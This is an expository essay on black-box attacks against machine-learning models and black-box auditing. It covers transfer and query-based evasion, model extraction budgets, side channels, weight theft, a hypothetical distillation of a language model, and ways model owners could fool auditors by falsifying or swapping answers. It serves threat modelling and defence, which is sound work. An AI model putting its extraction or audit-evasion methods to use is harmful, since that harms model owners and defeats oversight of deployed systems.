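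In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tested a query-only attack on a handwriting classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. The attack used neither the training data nor knowledge of the architecture. The researchers labelled a few pictures by querying the target, trained a surrogate model on them, and used the surrogate to choose more pictures to query. After six rounds, they altered pictures to mislead the surrogate and sent them to the target.

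| Starting pictures | Surrogate's accuracy | Altered pictures that the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from a public test set | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 that the researchers drew on a trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

Both surrogates were much worse at reading digits than the target, which was 94.97% accurate. The second needed only 6,400 labelled pictures. In a test on traffic signs, attacks from the least accurate surrogate (60.12%) transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. An operator therefore can't rule out evasion by showing that copies of its model are inaccurate.

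But the high rates depended on large alterations. In the MetaMind test, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The researchers say that people could still read the digits, but the change is not subtle. Alterations of up to 0.5 misled another target, which the researchers trained themselves, 85% of the time, while alterations of up to 0.25 misled it only 22% of the time. The rates also ranged from 43% to 76% across nine surrogate architectures, although the researchers describe the (surrogate's) architecture as having little effect.

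Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) report in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that the same approach, with only 800 queries, misled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) still list transfer among the main black-box methods of evasion. They cite research that found success depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. They also write that Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on scores, but Papernot and colleagues reported using labels. Operators therefore can't prevent this attack by withholding scores. However, success rates on small classifiers from 2016 are a poor guide to how often an attack on a current commercial system would transfer.

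A threat model that covers only extraction leaves out attackers who evade a classifier without using a surrogate. NIST reports that recent methods can do this by querying the classifier directly, typically fewer than 1,000 times. It also describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. Researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to avoid detection, using simple image edits instead of gradient calculations.

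### Other ways in

Side channels also weaken the black-box assumption. A remote customer can measure response times, which help estimate a language model's size. Someone near the hardware can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and NIST cites a study that recovered simple neural networks from such emissions. A face-recognition model may therefore be a black box to people who use it over the internet but not to someone who owns a door lock that runs it.

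The weights are also stored on servers and in backups, where staff, hosting companies and intruders may have access to them. A black-box attacker who steals the weights gains white-box access at once, and the query log won't record the theft.

Deliberately publishing a model's weights has the same effect, and can also expose related models. If a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, outsiders already have white-box access to the starting point. Krishna and colleagues used this access when they copied services built on BERT. The operator's threat model should then assume that the attacker knows the public weights, even though access to the finished service is black-box.

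### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can replace a key much faster than a whole system. Security engineers now apply the principle well beyond ciphers. They assume the attacker knows the design, and rely only on secrets they can protect and replace.

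A model's weights make a poor secret key because they are expensive to replace and every answer depends on them. A good cipher's output gives an attacker no practical way to find the key, but Tramèr and colleagues recovered all the weights of a logistic regression from an average of 41 answers. Some defences have a separate key, such as the secret number that determines a watermark. Their designers should assume that attackers know everything about the method except the key.

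NIST similarly recommends testing defences against strong attackers who adapt to them, and says that white-box tests mainly show how a system would fare in the worst case. It warns that most defences for machine learning are supported by experiments rather than proofs, so a new attack may defeat them.

None of this makes secrecy worthless, because it can buy time. If an attack needs Q queries and the attacker has a accounts that can each send r queries a day, it takes

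days = Q / (a × r)

An attacker who must make 100,000 queries, with a limit of 500 a day per account, needs 200 days with one account. If the operator replaces the model every 90 days, with changes large enough to make the old answers useless, that attacker would not finish in time. But an attacker with ten accounts needs only 20 days. The operator's estimate of how many accounts an attacker has is therefore as important as the limit itself.

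Delaying an attacker also helps protect some assets more than others. It helps a spam filter if spammers need a month to learn a rule that is used for only a week, but a patient gains little if their diagnosis leaks a month later than it otherwise would.

### Two threat models in full

The table sets out two hypothetical cases. In the first, a lender uses a fixed linear rule with 40 numerical features. Its website has an eligibility checker where anyone can type in figures and see whether the lender would approve the loan. In the second, a company sells access to a language model that returns only text.

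| | Lender's scoring rule | Language-model interface |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The weights and cut-off | The model's coding ability |
| Attacker | A broker who wants to coach applicants | A rival developer |
| Access | Approve or reject, for any figures | Generated text, through thousands of accounts |
| Knowledge | All 40 features, the type of rule, one approved and one rejected application | Public documentation, but not the architecture or training data; has its own strong base model |
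| Budget | 10,000 queries in a month | 16 million queries in three months |
| Success | A copy that gives the same decision on 99% of real applications | A student that scores ten points higher on a coding test than it would have without the answers |
| Remaining risk | The attack fits the budget many times over | Useful queries look like ordinary work, and stolen weights would bypass the interface |

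Lowd and Meek's boundary search needs at most about 840 queries for the lender's rule, so the lender should assume that brokers know it. Knowing the rule helps a dishonest applicant only if the lender believes false figures, so checking payslips before paying out protects the lender better than hiding the weights. Taking 15 of the features from a credit agency's records would also help, because a broker couldn't vary them at will and so couldn't run the search along them.

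The lender may also have to reveal more than a yes or no. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, and gives a refused bank loan as an example. Explanations such as counterfactuals can help an attacker, so the threat model should count them as part of the attacker's access.

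The language-model case is harder to settle because no public experiment shows whether 16 million answers would produce the ten-point gain. At 1,000 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that many answers would cost $160,000, which a rival developer could easily afford. The same attacker would almost certainly fail to extract the full set of weights, because no known method recovers them from text.

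### Where determinism changes the entries

Determinism affects the lender's budget row first. If the lender randomly reversed 10% of its decisions, independently for each query, a broker taking majority votes would need to repeat each query 17 times for 99% confidence. That would raise the total from 840 queries to 14,280, which exceeds the budget, though a search designed for noisy answers could still fit within it.

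The success row depends partly on whether the rule stays fixed, because a copy may go out of date. But if the lender changes only the cut-off each month, the broker can update the copy with about 20 queries.

The knowledge row should include the fact that the broker knows the rule is linear, because the figure of 840 queries depends on it.

Randomness in the language model's output helps the collector in some ways, because repeating a prompt gives different solutions to the same problem, all of which can serve as training examples. Sampling also lets the operator use a defence such as LADS, which controls the random draws across accounts. Replacing the model doesn't undo what the student has already learned.

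### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy is the most useful official guide for writing a threat model because it separates the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Query access is one of the six capabilities it lists. The others are control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, and limits on the attacker's control over training labels. According to the taxonomy, query limits and detection are defences against extraction, but motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them.

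The threat model also includes energy-latency attacks, which neither of the two cases covers. An attacker needs only black-box access to send inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time or electricity, which can slow the service for everyone else. An operator worried about this should list the service's availability as an asset.

*Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, gives the whole class of attacks a single rating of low to moderate difficulty and high consequence. It says extraction is relatively easy without safeguards such as access controls and query limits. The rating suits the lender's rule but would be misleading for the weights of a large language model. The guide also notes that attackers can use a copy as a "training range" to look for weaknesses before approaching the original.

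MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and NIST refers readers to it for examples of evasion that researchers have demonstrated against malware detectors. It helps an operator notice attacks missing from its threat model, but it can't fill in that model's budget and success rows. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) relates academic findings to ATLAS and other standards. It recommends that black-box studies disclose their limits on queries and computing. Without those figures, an operator can't tell whether the attacker it is worried about could carry out a published attack.

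### Auditors with only black-box access

Outside auditors often have the same access as an attacker. Casper and colleagues found that, as of early 2024, the publicly known voluntary external audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on queries. They argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

Auditors with query-only access can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss rare failures, such as behaviour that only a particular password triggers. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, an auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer, and so can't predict what would happen without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

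An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for failures, examine internal states, and retrain the model to check for harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. To limit leaks, they suggest legal agreements, secure rooms and remote access that doesn't allow copying.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits work on any kind of model, carry less risk than audits with deeper access, and test how the system behaves in practice. One can accept this and still want more access for more demanding audits. But the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect the system's behaviour in practice goes too far. That holds only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone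 else, and US agencies now advise companies to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An auditor who sends thousands of unusual queries could be mistaken for a distiller and given altered answers.

Queries are well suited to some audit questions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender approves two groups of applicants at different rates. The gap is

gap = Pr[approved | group 1] − Pr[approved | group 2]

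By Hoeffding's inequality, decisions on 1,476 random applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap between the groups to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the rule is. Those 2,952 decisions would be far too few to recover a deep network's weights, though they could be enough to copy a simple rule.

### Fairness queries that reveal less

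Ajarra and Basu try to let auditors measure the gap in approval rates between two groups without giving them the means to copy the model. In their cross-group query, the auditor submits one applicant from each group and receives only the difference between the two decisions, where approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. The average difference over many pairs estimates the gap.

The auditor can infer both decisions from an answer of 1 or −1, but can't tell from an answer of 0 whether the lender approved both applicants or rejected both. If the approval rates are 60% and 50% and the auditor pairs applicants at random, half of the answers will be 1 or −1.

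Ajarra and Basu prove that a narrow version of extracting the model from such answers is NP-hard. Given a list of candidate models and a list of permitted pairs, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most B pairs would be enough to tell every candidate apart. An attacker who can use more pairs than the smallest sufficient set contains doesn't have to solve this problem.

The proof also holds when the attacker can see individual decisions. In the cases it constructs, every candidate model approves the first applicant in each pair, so the difference always reveals the decision on the second. Choosing the smallest set of ordinary label queries is therefore just as hard in those cases. Attackers can nevertheless copy many models from labels.

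For example, if an auditor knows that the lender would reject a certain applicant from group 2, pairing that person with any applicant from group 1 reveals the lender's decision on the group 1 applicant. The auditor could then run the boundary search in about 840 queries, as before. Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that unrestricted pairs can reveal labels. In their method, the auditor chooses from pairs drawn at random in advance. This restriction protects the model more convincingly than the hardness result does.

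The experiments used small classifiers trained on criminal-justice, credit and student records. After 1,000 queries, the method generally estimated the gap more accurately than the two simpler approaches tested, and several candidate models still fitted the answers. When the true model was among the candidates, reconstructing the model sometimes gave almost no error.

An owner may also falsify some answers to hide unfairness. To deal with this, the auditor queries several similar pairs and takes the most common answer, much as an attacker deals with random noise. In one test on a linear model, the owner could falsify answers with a probability of up to 40%. The error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstructing the model rose from 0 to 0.074.

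This works only if the owner falsifies fewer than half of the answers and similar pairs usually have the same true answer. An owner who recognises the auditor could use a different, fairer model to answer every query, and repeating queries wouldn't reveal the switch. The auditor would be more likely to detect it by sending some of the same applications through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the decisions.
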